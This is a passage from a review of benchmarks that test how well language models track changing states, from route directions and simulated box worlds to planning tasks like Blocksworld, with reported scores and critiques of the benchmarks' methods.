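The breakdown by analysis is less convincing. With four people answering four questions, each cell contains 16 judgments, so the highest possible score below 100% is 15 out of 16, or 93.75%. But the paper reports cells at 99%, 98% and 96%. These figures can't all be plain accuracies, even if the overall average is right.

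Pallagani and colleagues also ran six larger models. The table shows percentages pooled over the three domains for four of the eight analyses, and the average over all eight, calculated from their scores.

| | Available expressions | Interval | Type-state | Concurrency | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48 | 45 | 83 | 69 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 25 | 39 | 79 | 69 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 33 | 34 | 82 | 70 | 59.6 |
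| Phi-4 14B | 29 | 42 | 80 | 66 | 57.1 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 12 | 31 | 78 | 69 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 14 | 29 | 58 | 54 | 41.1 |

All six did worse than the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which scored 82.6%. None of the six is a reasoning model, so the comparison suggests that working through the question in writing matters more here than size. On concurrency, answering "no" every time would score at least 67%, because the route and recipe answers are always "no". No model beat that by more than three points.

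In the paper's table, interval questions are the hardest only for DeepSeek-V3, though the text describes them as the hardest for every model. The other five models did worst on available expressions, where "yes" is the right answer to every question about routes and recipes. Qwen2.5 72B got at most 75 of the 300 available-expressions questions right, so it must have answered "no" to at least 125 of the 200 about routes and recipes.

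This consistent disagreement may be due more to the definition than to the models. One sample question asks whether step 11 of a route, a turn onto Reservoir Street, is "available" in step 12, a turn onto Highland Street. Under FABLE's rules it is, because places the driver has already reached remain available. A reader could as reasonably answer no, because the driver has left Reservoir Street.

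Pallagani and colleagues suggested that training on code might help, because Granite scored high on available expressions in the first set of results. The two larger code models' scores of 12% and 14% are strong evidence against that. Models of that period also had trouble with the original form of the task. *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?* (2025) reports poor results for GPT-4o, Gemini, CodeLlama and a smaller model on three kinds of program analysis, including data flow. Training models on these analyses didn't make them better at writing or summarising code.

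There appear to be no published FABLE scores for larger reasoning models or for any model released since early 2025.

### Other tests built on routes

Route directions are convenient for testing because mapping software supplies the correct path. In *TurnBack*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used 36,000 walking routes in 12 cities and asked models to write directions for the way back. A program traced each answer on the map and counted it as a success if it ended within 20 metres of the original starting point. Easy routes averaged about 5 turns and hard ones about 13. The table shows the percentage of successful returns for four of the 11 models.

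| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.5 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.3 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 6.3 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.1 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

These scores are very low for a task that can be done without a map. To reverse "walk 300 metres east, turn left, walk 500 metres north", a person can start from the end and write "walk 500 metres south, turn right, walk 300 metres west". The person reverses the order of the stretches, flips each compass direction and swaps left and right turns. Swapping only the words within each instruction fails, because a turn at the start of a stretch comes at its end on the way back.

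Luo and colleagues noticed that models often swapped words in this way, and wrote their prompt to discourage it. They regard any such textual inversion as superficial, but it is a sound method when done properly, so the prompt may have steered models away from the easiest correct solution. The comparison includes neither people nor a simple program that applies the rule, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the models and how much from converting the text into paths.

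In a separate check that comes closer to state tracking, Luo and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the direction of the end point from the start on 100 routes at each difficulty level. It was wrong on 32% of the easy routes, 56% of the medium ones and 85% of the hard ones. One set of instructions was to go 100 metres west, turn right and go 300 metres. The model placed the end point southwest of the start instead of northwest.

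Luo and colleagues blame the architecture of language models, but their experiment with maps makes this less certain. Adding a street map to the prompt raised GPT-4o's success rate on 200 easy routes in Toronto from 6.4% to 43.7%. As they point out, the map might help the model reason about space or let it avoid reasoning from the text.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained models with the design of GPT-2 from scratch to predict the next turn in turn-by-turn directions from Manhattan taxi rides. The best model chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' predictions looked little like Manhattan, and they concluded that the models hadn't learned the city's layout.

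In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activations of one of these models and reached a different conclusion. In the map test, the start and the destination were typically 32 moves apart, whereas training rides began 9 moves from their goal. The model made an illegal move on 8.5% of the test rides, but the researchers could still read the taxi's current intersection from the model's activations 99% of the time.

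Beckmann and colleagues found the same in a second of the original tests, which compares two routes that end at the same intersection. If a model tracks its position, any continuation that is likely after one route should also be likely after the other. Of the 146 pairs of routes they inspected, 94 failed this test, but in all 146 the activations identified the correct intersection after both routes. The errors came later, on long and unfamiliar continuations, where the signal for the current position became weak and similar intersections interfered with it. A wrong turn in the output was therefore poor evidence that the model had lost track of its position by the end of the two routes.

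## Simulated worlds where every state is known

Beckmann and colleagues could check a taxi's position because the street map fixes where each turn leads. Researchers can get the same certainty about a story by generating it with a program. The program sets up a small world, picks an action that is possible there, updates the world, writes a sentence about the action and repeats. It stores the full state at every point, which avoids the kind of disagreement annotators had over ProPara's locations. Researchers can also lengthen the story or add an entity without changing anything else, which is hardly possible with a real recipe. The drawback is that the generated prose is unlike anything people would normally write.

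### bAbI and SCONE

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, a set of 20 tasks whose stories come from a simulator modelled on text adventure games. Characters walk between rooms and pick up, drop or hand over objects, and the simulator rules out impossible actions, such as dropping something the character isn't holding. In one story, John is in the playground, John picks up the football and Bob goes to the kitchen. To answer where the football is, a model has to combine the first two facts.

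Weston and colleagues trained each system on 1,000 questions per task and counted 95% accuracy as a pass, a threshold they call arbitrary. An LSTM, a common type of neural network at the time, averaged 49% and got only 20% on questions that combine two or three facts. Their best system averaged 93%, but its training data also marked which sentences mattered for each answer. The stories use about 150 words, usually with four characters, six places and three objects. The researchers warned that such tasks complement real data and don't replace it. EntNet's results support this warning, since it did well on stories of this kind but later failed on ProPara.

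In *Simpler Context-Dependent Logical Forms via Model Projections*, Long, Pasupat and Liang (2016) had a program generate the states and people write the text. Crowd workers saw a sequence of six states and described the five changes between them. The resulting dataset, SCONE, has three worlds: beakers of coloured liquid, people on a stage, and a row of shapes. Workers wrote phrases like "throw the rest out" and "he moves back", which make sense only to a reader who knows the current state. To encourage such phrases, Long and colleagues removed the position markers from the stage world, because workers otherwise found it easier to write "position 2" than to refer back to someone.

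Their systems learned only from the texts and final states. After five instructions, the best accuracy was 52% for the beakers, 28% for the shapes and 15% for the stage.

### Beakers that stay the same

In 2021, Belinda Li and two colleagues used the beaker world to look for representations of state inside language models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's internal activations what each beaker held after each instruction. The probe was right about 75% of the time, which looked like good evidence of state tracking.

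Kim and Schuster (2023) reanalysed this result in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. The world has seven beakers and an instruction changes at most two of them, so in 62.7% of cases the probed beaker was still in its initial state. In another 24.9% it had been emptied, which can be inferred from an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what the beaker held before. The probe was right 86.8% of the time on these easy cases, which made up 87.6% of the total, and 3.1% of the time on the rest.

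### The boxes test

Kim and Schuster then designed their own test around four rules. The states should not follow patterns common in ordinary text, such as eggs ending up in bowls. No single word or phrase should reveal the answer. Any training examples should share few words with the test, and a model should not be able to succeed by filling slots in a familiar template.

The simulated world has seven boxes, each holding up to three everyday objects from a list of 100. A scenario describes the contents of all the boxes, then gives 12 random operations, each of which puts a new object into a box, removes one, or moves one to another box. No operation empties a box outright, since that would make the box's earlier history irrelevant. The model must complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains". An answer is correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. The order doesn't matter.

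The table follows a short example that Tang and colleagues give.

| | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 | Boxes 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | apple | peach | clock, jar | one object each |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar | same |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock | same |
| Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock | same |
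| Operations that affected the box | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A model that ignored all three operations and copied the initial description would still get four of the seven boxes right. Kim and Schuster kept questions that could be answered this way but reported them separately. They asked about every box before the first operation and after each of the 12 operations, for 91 questions per scenario. They reported accuracy by the number of operations that had affected the box.

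They also set a demanding baseline, which picks up to three objects at random from those that appeared in the same clause as the box. For Box 1 in the example, the candidates are the peach, the watch and the apple, so a guess of three objects must be correct. If the baseline picks zero, one, two or three objects equally often, it gets this question right a quarter of the time.

### Early results and the role of code

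Of the four models in the main comparison, only OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from the GPT-3.5 series, consistently beat the baseline on boxes whose contents had changed. It still gave the full contents of a box more than 25% of the time after seven operations. The older GPT-3 and two versions of Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial description.

Kim and Schuster suspected that the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-3 models came from training on program code, which only the GPT-3.5 models had seen a lot of. Feedback from human raters was the other possible explanation, but a GPT-3.5 model trained without it also did well, and GPT-3 models further trained on human demonstrations did not. Training on code could plausibly help with state tracking, because writing a working program requires knowing what its variables hold at each line.

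OpenAI disclosed little about these models, so the evidence was indirect. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) therefore compared open models with versions trained further on code. Code Llama, for example, is Llama 2 trained on 500 billion more tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly code. Code training clearly helped Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters and DeepSeek at 7 billion, which was trained on 2 trillion more tokens. It made little difference to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 or to Google's Gemma 8B, so the paper's claim of consistent improvements across model families and sizes is too strong. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama also trained to follow instructions, got 64.9% of the changed boxes right.

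Extra training on mathematics brought no consistent gain, but it used much less text than the training on code. A lot of further training on code helped, though it is less clear how much of the benefit is specific to code, because no comparison model received the same amount of extra ordinary text.

Comparing Llama 7B with FLoat, a version of it trained on arithmetic, shows why the split by operations matters. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

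| | All boxes | Boxes no operation affected | Other boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 28.7 | 97.9 | 4.3 |
| FLoat | 27.6 | 89.3 | 5.9 |

Llama has the higher pooled score, but its lead comes entirely from copying. Neither model beat the random baseline on the boxes that operations had affected.

Small models can learn the test if trained on it. Kim and Schuster fine-tuned T5, which has roughly 250 million parameters, and it reached nearly perfect accuracy. When trained on scenarios with at most two operations, it still got more than 45% of the longer ones right. Without pretraining, the same network learned almost nothing except to answer that the box was empty. Accuracy dropped sharply when the test used different wording from the training examples, so T5 had partly learned the phrasing.

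### How much tracking the boxes test requires

The standard test's design rules allow a shortcut. Every operation names the objects it affects, so the last sentence that mentions an object determines where that object is. In the example, the watch is in Box 1 because one sentence puts it there and no later sentence mentions it. A model can collect these last mentions when it reaches the question, without working out the states in between. Tang and colleagues found that the models they examined do something close to this, and used the finding to predict errors that the original test had missed.

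Kim and Schuster had already built a harder variant with an operation that moves "the contents of" one box to another without listing them, so the model has to know what the first box holds at that moment. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline after a few operations, but its accuracy fell quickly toward the baseline as the number of operations grew. T5 was no longer nearly perfect even after training on the new operation, and almost all of its mistakes were on questions that depended on that operation. The scores on the standard test therefore probably overstate how well these models follow a chain of changes.

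### Swaps and switches

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) uses three even smaller worlds, each with up to ten updates. In the first, three people stand in a line and swap places. In the second, one person holds an apple, one holds a banana and one holds nothing, and they swap what they are holding. In the third, five switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off.

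The shortcut doesn't work on the hand-swapping task, because a sentence such as "Person A swaps hands with Person C" doesn't mention the apple. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on this task, based on 50 stories at each length.

| | No swaps | 2 swaps | 5 swaps | 10 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring all swaps | 100 | 40 | 40 | 34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 45 | 31 | 38 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, chain of thought | 100 | 47 | 35 | 36 |
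| Llama 3 70B | 100 | 58 | 32 | 24 |
| Llama 3 70B, chain of thought | 100 | 72 | 82 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 |

All the models answered perfectly when there were no swaps, so they understood the question. After five swaps, GPT-3.5 and the plain version of Llama did no better than a responder that ignores the swaps. Writing out the steps mostly solved the problem for Llama but did not help GPT-3.5 beyond the first swap.

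GPT-4o was nearly perfect even when not asked for a chain of thought. But Rezaee and colleagues noticed that its answers got longer as the number of updates grew, with a correlation of 0.85 (0.91 when they asked for reasoning). It was evidently writing out the steps anyway, so its scores are weak evidence of what it can do without writing them out. Ten updates are also few compared with the dozens of steps in many real procedures.

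The light switches were easier for Llama 3 70B. Without a chain of thought, it got 88% right after five presses and 68% after ten. Each switch sets a light to on or off regardless of its previous state, so the answer depends only on the last press that affects the room, much as "drain" empties a beaker whatever it held before.

Two further experiments, on the people in a line, show that a change meant to make tracking harder can make it easier. Scores did not fall with five people instead of three, probably because the swaps more often left the two people in the question in the same relative order, so the initial description gave the right answer. Models did better when people moved by a number of places instead of swapping, even though this added arithmetic. They added up all of one person's moves and ignored everyone else, which is impossible with swaps.

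### Actions that do not happen

Real text also mentions actions that nobody took. *Multi-Constraint State Tracking with Negation* (Sar, Puri and colleagues, 2026) presents 100,847 questions about offices, hospitals, shops and nine other settings. In the paper's example, Emma picks up a book and later does not place it on the shelf. She still has the book, but a model that treats the second action as done will answer that it is on the shelf.

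The stories have five levels of difficulty. Level 1 has two people, three objects, three to five actions and no negation. Level 5 has up to eight people, ten objects and 25 actions, about 40% of them negated, and the people move on a 10 × 10 grid. The best of 14 models, GPT-4o, averaged 59.3%, falling from 78.4% at level 1 to 34.7% at level 5. Humans averaged 94.3%, falling from 97.3% to 86.7%.

To isolate negation, Sar and colleagues compared matched stories with and without negated actions.

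| | Without negation (%) | With negation (%) | Drop in points | Drop relative to first score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.4 | 49.3 | 23.1 | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.8 | 48.1 | 23.7 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.1 | 45.7 | 23.4 | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 65.4 | 41.2 | 24.2 | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.2 | 39.8 | 23.4 | 37% |

The paper's abstract gives the loss as 23 to 32%, which seems to mix percentage points with relative loss. The scores fell by 23 to 24 percentage points, or about a third of the original score. In a sample of 500 errors, 47% came from treating a negated action as done, compared with 11% of the errors people made. Telling the models to leave the state unchanged after "does not" barely helped. GPT-4o scored 54.2% with a plain prompt, 58.1% with a chain of thought and 59.3% with the explicit rule.

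Some of these results are hard to reconcile with other tests. GPT-4o tracked ten hand swaps almost perfectly, yet here it missed more than a fifth of the questions about stories with at most five actions and no negation. Some of the failures may be due to wording, since answers are scored by exact match. The five models with published details also lost strangely similar amounts between level 1 and level 5, from 42.7 to 43.7 points each. Sar and colleagues take this as a sign that the levels are well calibrated, but in the other simulated worlds stronger models lost much less than weaker ones as stories got longer. Someone should repeat the test with newer models, because all 14 models tested date from 2024 or earlier and none is a reasoning model.

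The simulator also let Sar and colleagues vary the characters' names within the same story templates. GPT-4o got 61.2% right with Western names and 55.2% with African ones.

### Short stories and human readers

Kim and Schuster expected that most people could not hold the contents of seven numbered boxes in memory. Karolina Drożdż and Micha Heilbron wanted a test closer to ordinary reading, and to know how well people do on it. Their study, *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, uses short stories about someone tidying a room. In one, Emma puts a photo in the basket and notices a pen in the box. She moves the pen to the drawer, finds a watch there and puts the watch in the basket. The reader then has to say where the watch is.

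The stories come in five levels, from one object in one place to four objects in four places. Drożdż and Heilbron recruited 48 native English speakers, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. Some questions were open-ended and others were multiple-choice. Participants saw only the first four levels because a pilot had shown that the fourth was already taxing.

| | Level 1 | Level 4 | Average, levels 1 to 4 |
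|---|---|---|---|
| People, open question | 87.2% | 65.0% | 75.3% |
| People, choice of answers | 89.0% | 76.0% | 79.3% |

These averages exclude people who scored below 50% on a task, seven on the open questions and five on the choice questions. Whether the object in the question came early or late in the story made no significant difference. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that complexity, not length, makes the stories harder for readers. Their control rules out an advantage for recently mentioned objects, but the more complex stories were also longer, so it doesn't fully separate length from complexity.

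Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed near 100% at every level, including the fifth. Smaller models also did surprisingly well when they only had to choose between two continuations of a story. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to a correct continuation, in which the character later takes the photo out of the bag, and a wrong one, in which she takes it out of the drawer. Scores for Pythia, a family of open models, rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million.

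Replacing "key" and "wallet" with invented words, or with unlikely items such as a volcano or silence, changed the models' accuracy by less than three points, so the models weren't relying on which objects usually go where.

### Why 410 million parameters were enough

In the boxes test, by contrast, models without extensive code training struggled even at 7 billion parameters and more. Much of that gap comes from the kind of answer each test requires. In the stories, Pythia only had to assign a higher probability to the correct one of two continuations, so chance was 50%. When Pythia and the other base models, which have no training in following instructions, had to write the location themselves, they scored at or below chance. Instruction-trained versions of OLMo 2, another open model family, scored 55.3% on these open questions with 1 billion parameters, 65.6% with 13 billion and 93.5%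 with 32 billion. The human average was 75.3%, though the models' averages also include the harder fifth level. The claim of human-level tracking at 410 million parameters therefore holds only for choosing between continuations.

Some of the choices may be easier than they look. In several printed examples, the wrong continuation has the character take the object out of a container the story never mentions. A model could get those right by favoring words that already appear in the story, without tracking where anything is.

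The two tests also differ in what a correct answer requires. "Where is the watch?" has one answer, and in all the printed stories it is in the last sentence that names the object. "What does Box 1 contain?" requires the model to check every object that was ever in the box and list the contents without error. A model that is right about each object 90% of the time, independently, would list three objects correctly only 73% of the time. In the printed stories, no object goes into more than two containers, while up to seven operations can affect a single box.

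Human performance depends on the test conditions. People in the story experiment had to answer quickly and had little chance to take notes. That suits a study of how readers follow a story as it unfolds, but the results are a poor guide to what people can do with the text in front of them. Kim and Schuster report that they themselves had no trouble with the boxes when they could reread the description, although they didn't test anyone else. A language model can always look back at its whole prompt, so comparing it with people who can reread is arguably fairer.

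These results don't settle whether a model needs to be trained on code. Pythia and OLMo 2 both had some code in their training data, as Drożdż and Heilbron point out, and nobody has yet tested a model that had none on their stories.

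## Planning domains: which actions are allowed and what they change

The simulators behind bAbI and the boxes test generate only possible actions, so a model never has to judge whether an action is allowed. Planning domains list every action's preconditions, so they can be used to test this. Some of FABLE's questions come from plans in such domains. Other benchmarks use only planning domains, with questions about single actions or whole plans, or tasks where the model must produce a plan that reaches a goal.

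### One action in Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a small world in which a hand moves blocks on a table, one at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. In PDDL, the stacking action looks like this:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?top ?bottom)
  :precondition (and (holding ?top) (clear ?bottom))
  :effect (and (on ?top ?bottom) (clear ?top) (hand-empty)
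               (not (holding ?top)) (not (clear ?bottom))))
```

The question marks introduce variables, which can stand for any two blocks. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. The effects that begin with "not" are the delete list, and the others are the add list.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives a sample problem in which a blue block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the blue one. The table shows the four-step solution. Two other blocks, red and yellow, stay on the tabletop throughout.

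| | Blue block | Orange block | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | on orange, clear | on table | empty |
| Unstack blue from orange | in hand | on table, clear | holding blue |
| Put down blue | on table, clear | on table, clear | empty |
| Pick up orange | on table, clear | in hand | holding orange |
| Stack orange on blue | on table | on blue, clear | empty |

A planner might mistakenly skip the first two steps, pick up the orange block and stack it on the blue one. The first of these actions is illegal because the orange block isn't clear. VAL, a program that Richard Howey and two colleagues published in 2004, catches such errors. It starts from the initial state, checks each action's preconditions before updating the state, and checks the goal after the last action. It would reject this plan at step 1. It would also reject a plan that stopped once the blue block was on the table, even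 though all its actions are legal, because the goal isn't met.

Each check compares a few preconditions with the current facts, so VAL's verdict is as certain for a thousand steps as for four. VAL also accepts every plan that works, so a model is not penalized for choosing a different valid order, whereas it can be on StepBench.

One drawback of planning domains is stilted text, because programs write the English by filling in templates. ACPBench, the benchmark by Kokel and colleagues, contains phrases such as "exchange guitar of zoe with necklace of vic". They first tried having language models write the templates, found the results unreliable and had five researchers write them instead. A planning domain also contains only what its author wrote down. A reader of ProPara had to infer that a generator uses up its fuel, whereas nothing in Blocksworld wears out or breaks unless an action's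 effects include it.

The proof of correctness covers only the formal world, not its English translation. One question in a later version of the benchmark is about what changes when a package is loaded into a truck at some location. The expected answer is that the package is now in the truck and no longer at the location. Many people would say it is still at the location until the truck drives off, and the question's description of the world doesn't make clear which answer is right.

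### The seven tasks of ACPBench

ACPBench breaks planning into seven smaller tasks and tests each in 13 domains, including Blocksworld, a ferry that carries one car at a time, and household chores. The examples below apply the tasks to the start of the blue and orange problem.

| Task | What the model has to judge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | whether an action is allowed now | picking up orange: no |
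| Progression | what an action changes | unstacking blue makes orange clear |
| Reachability | whether a fact can ever become true | blue on top of itself: never |
| Action reachability | whether an action can ever become allowed | stacking orange on itself: never |
| Validation | whether a list of actions is a plan | pick up orange, stack it on blue: no |
| Justification | whether a plan contains unnecessary actions | picking up red and putting it down first: yes |
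| Landmarks | what must be true at some point in every plan | the hand holds orange |

The orange block cannot be stacked on itself because the hand would have to be holding the block while the block was clear, and these conditions can each be true but not at the same time. Action reachability is harder than reachability because a model has to consider whether several facts can be true together.

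The questions are either yes/no or have four options. In the first tests, from 2024, GPT-4o averaged 82% on yes/no questions and about 75% on four-option ones, while the reasoning model o1-preview averaged 90% and 87%. Kokel and colleagues write that o1-preview made no notable progress on yes/no questions, but they compare it with whichever of 22 ordinary models did best on each task. Its yes/no average was almost eight points higher than GPT-4o's.

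### Questions without options

A planner has to find the legal actions itself, without a list of options, so *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) turns the same seven tasks into open-ended questions. It adds an eighth task, naming an action that brings the goal one step closer. The benchmark has 1,040 questions, ten for each combination of task and domain.

Open questions often have many correct answers, so checking against one stored answer isn't enough. Suppose a model is asked for a landmark, a fact that must be true at some point in every plan, and answers that the hand is holding the orange block. The grader adds the fact "the hand has never held orange", which starts true and becomes false if the hand picks up or unstacks the orange block. It then runs an ordinary planner to search for a plan that reaches the goal with that fact still true. If no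 such plan exists, the model's answer is right.

The next table compares the three formats. The last row has one score per model because the task exists only as an open question.

| Correct answers (%) | GPT-4o, yes/no | GPT-4o, four options | GPT-4o, open | o1-preview, yes/no | o1-preview, four options | o1-preview, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | 97 | 89 | 25 | 93 | 95 | 44 |
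| Progression | 95 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 | 89 |
| Reachability | 79 | 77 | 32 | 87 | 86 | 66 |
| Action reachability | 58 | 53 | 1 | 73 | 85 | 12 |
| Validation | 62 | 54 | 62 | 90 | 63 | 26 |
| Justification | 88 | 81 | 54 | 88 | 89 | 46 |
| Landmarks | 95 | 79 | 29 | 98 | 96 | 56 |
| Next action | – | – | 55 | – | – | 80 |

The models did best on progression, so they could predict fairly well what an action changes. Action reachability was the hardest task, and the best of the 15 models got 13%. Even o1-preview's 16 correct answers on that task show little reasoning. Nine were "none", in cases where every action is reachable, and four relied on the fact that a block can't be stacked on or unstacked from itself.

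Applicability tests a basic skill, but it was the second hardest task, with a best score of 44%. The model must list every legal action and no others. When Kokel and colleagues gave partial credit for incomplete lists, o1-preview's score rose to 57%.

Some of the other failures have little to do with states. In the validation task, the model gives the position of the first illegal action in a plan. o1-preview got only 26% right, but 86% of its wrong answers were off by one, so about 90% of its answers were within one step of the right place. On progression, it sometimes missed that a block becomes clear when the hand stacks it on another, which follows from the domain's convention that a held block isn't clear. Adding the PDDL files to the English description raised the progression score of DeepSeek V3, an ordinary language model, from 76% to 88%, and its applicability score from 21% to 32%.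 The English-only test evidently measures, in part, how well a model guesses the rules that the English leaves out.

The researchers also capped answers at 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for OpenAI's two open-weight models. On the four-option questions, o1-preview had used about 5,700 tokens on average, so the cap probably made reasoning models' scores too low. For example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 5% on applicability, while the non-reasoning DeepSeek V3 scored 21%.

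### Indirect effects

In ACPBench, every change is listed as an effect of some action. Real actions also have consequences that follow from general facts. Suppose a domain has the rule that anything inside a container is wherever the container is. Driving a truck then also moves the parcels inside it, although the listed effects of driving cover only the truck. If one parcel contains a letter, the letter moves too, by the same rule.

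Researchers call such indirect effects ramifications. They break the convention that everything missing from an action's list of effects stays the same, so a reader has to apply the general rules after each action until nothing more changes. The logistics domain avoids the problem by giving a package in a truck no location of its own, so driving the truck doesn't have to change the package's location.

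ActionReasoningBench includes questions with indirect effects. It spans eight domains and sequences of up to 19 actions. The questions cover single facts, whole states, whether actions are possible, the effects of actions, counts, and combinations of these. GPT-4o solved none of the questions with indirect effects, and o1-preview solved 18.4%. Both models date from 2024, so these scores are out of date. The benchmark relies on a language model to grade free-form answers, which Kokel and colleagues consider less robust than their own symbolic checks.

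### The same world in other words

PlanBench has two tasks that test state tracking directly. In one, a model gets a plan and must decide whether it works. If it doesn't, the model must name the first impossible action and a missing precondition, or a part of the goal that the plan doesn't achieve. In the other, the model gets a starting state and a series of legal actions and must write out the final state. In 2023, GPT-4 got 58.6% of the 600 plan checks right and 31.8% of the final states. It wrote valid plans for 34.3% of the problems.

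All of these prompts spell out the rules of Blocksworld, so in principle a model needs no outside knowledge. To test whether models work from the rules, Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the words with misleading ones and called the result Mystery Blocksworld. Here is the stacking action in both versions.

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Action | stack A on B | overcome A from B |
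| Preconditions | the hand holds A; B is clear | pain A; province B |
| Becomes true | A is on B; A is clear; the hand is empty | A craves B; province A; harmony |
| Becomes false | the hand holds A; B is clear | pain A; province B |

The two versions are the same problem to a planning program. GPT-4 produced valid plans 34.3% of the time in the ordinary version, 4.3% in the other, and 2% when random strings replaced the words. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its successes in the ordinary version were more likely due to pattern matching than to reasoning. For a few years, these results were the standard evidence that language models can't plan.

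### Planning results since 2025

That evidence is out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) introduces 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the new Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 steps. The models received the PDDL files and two solved examples from other domains, and had no tools. VAL checked every plan. The table gives the number of problems solved, including results from a later update that added Gemini 3.1 Pro.

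| | Ordinary names | Obscured names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks, was the best of the three planners. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems over Scorpion Maidu comes from two domains with repetitive solutions, Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 89 of 90 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 156. The planners run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds, whereas the models need large clusters of graphics processors.

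Obscured names still lower the scores, but much less than they did for GPT-4. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 14 problems out of 245. In its written reasoning, it often recognised a familiar domain despite the random strings, for instance by noticing that the rules described pushing boxes on a grid. This happened in four domains, including Blocksworld, and never in the other four. Recognition doesn't seem to explain the result, since the model lost seven problems in each group.

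PlanBench may be close to solved, though the evidence is mixed. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, December 2025) presents a system that uses language models to write PDDL for a planner, and compares it with the models alone. In the updated results, Gemini 3 Flash alone scored between 96.8% and 99.2% on four PlanBench sets, including 97.0% on Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 alone scored between 7.3% and 49.3%.

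The GPT-5.4 result is hard to believe, because the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the same sets and GPT-5 did well on the much harder problems of Corrêa and colleagues. The grading may be at fault, because GPT-5-mini compared each answer with a reference plan in plain English, and a problem can have several valid plans. La Malfa and colleagues report averages over three runs of 50 problems, so every score should be a multiple of two thirds of a percentage point. The GPT-5.4 scores are, but the Gemini scores aren't (99.2% of 150 answers would be 148.8), so the test of Gemini must have differed from the description. Repeating this test with VAL as the judge would settle most of these doubts.

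### Shortest plans

A valid plan can be wasteful. In one PlanBench example, GPT-4 reached the goal in six steps, two of which moved a block that wasn't in the way. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether models find the shortest plan. Finding one is usually expensive, so they built Blocksworld problems whose shortest length follows from a formula:

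length = 2 × (number of blocks on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

Each block in the way takes two actions to clear, one to lift it off and one to put it on the table. The lowest goal block stays where it is, and each of the others takes two actions to move onto the new tower. If three goal blocks have 0, 2 and 3 blocks on top of them, the shortest plan has 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 14 actions.

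The Google DeepMind researchers found that their company's Gemini 3 Pro produced shortest plans for problems with more than 100 goal blocks. The planner LAMA began to have difficulty at about 25, and a planner that guarantees the shortest plan solved none of the problems within its 60-second limit. The researchers also rewrote the problems as operations on an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or stacking. The model still found shortest plans, but it began to fail occasionally at around 90 goal blocks and consistently after 150.

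Bohnet and colleagues report that the model solved about 58% of the problems in this series and found the shortest plan for 21%, so more than half of its valid plans were longer than necessary. This contradicts their description of the model as matching the shortest possible length perfectly.

### What a valid plan shows about state tracking

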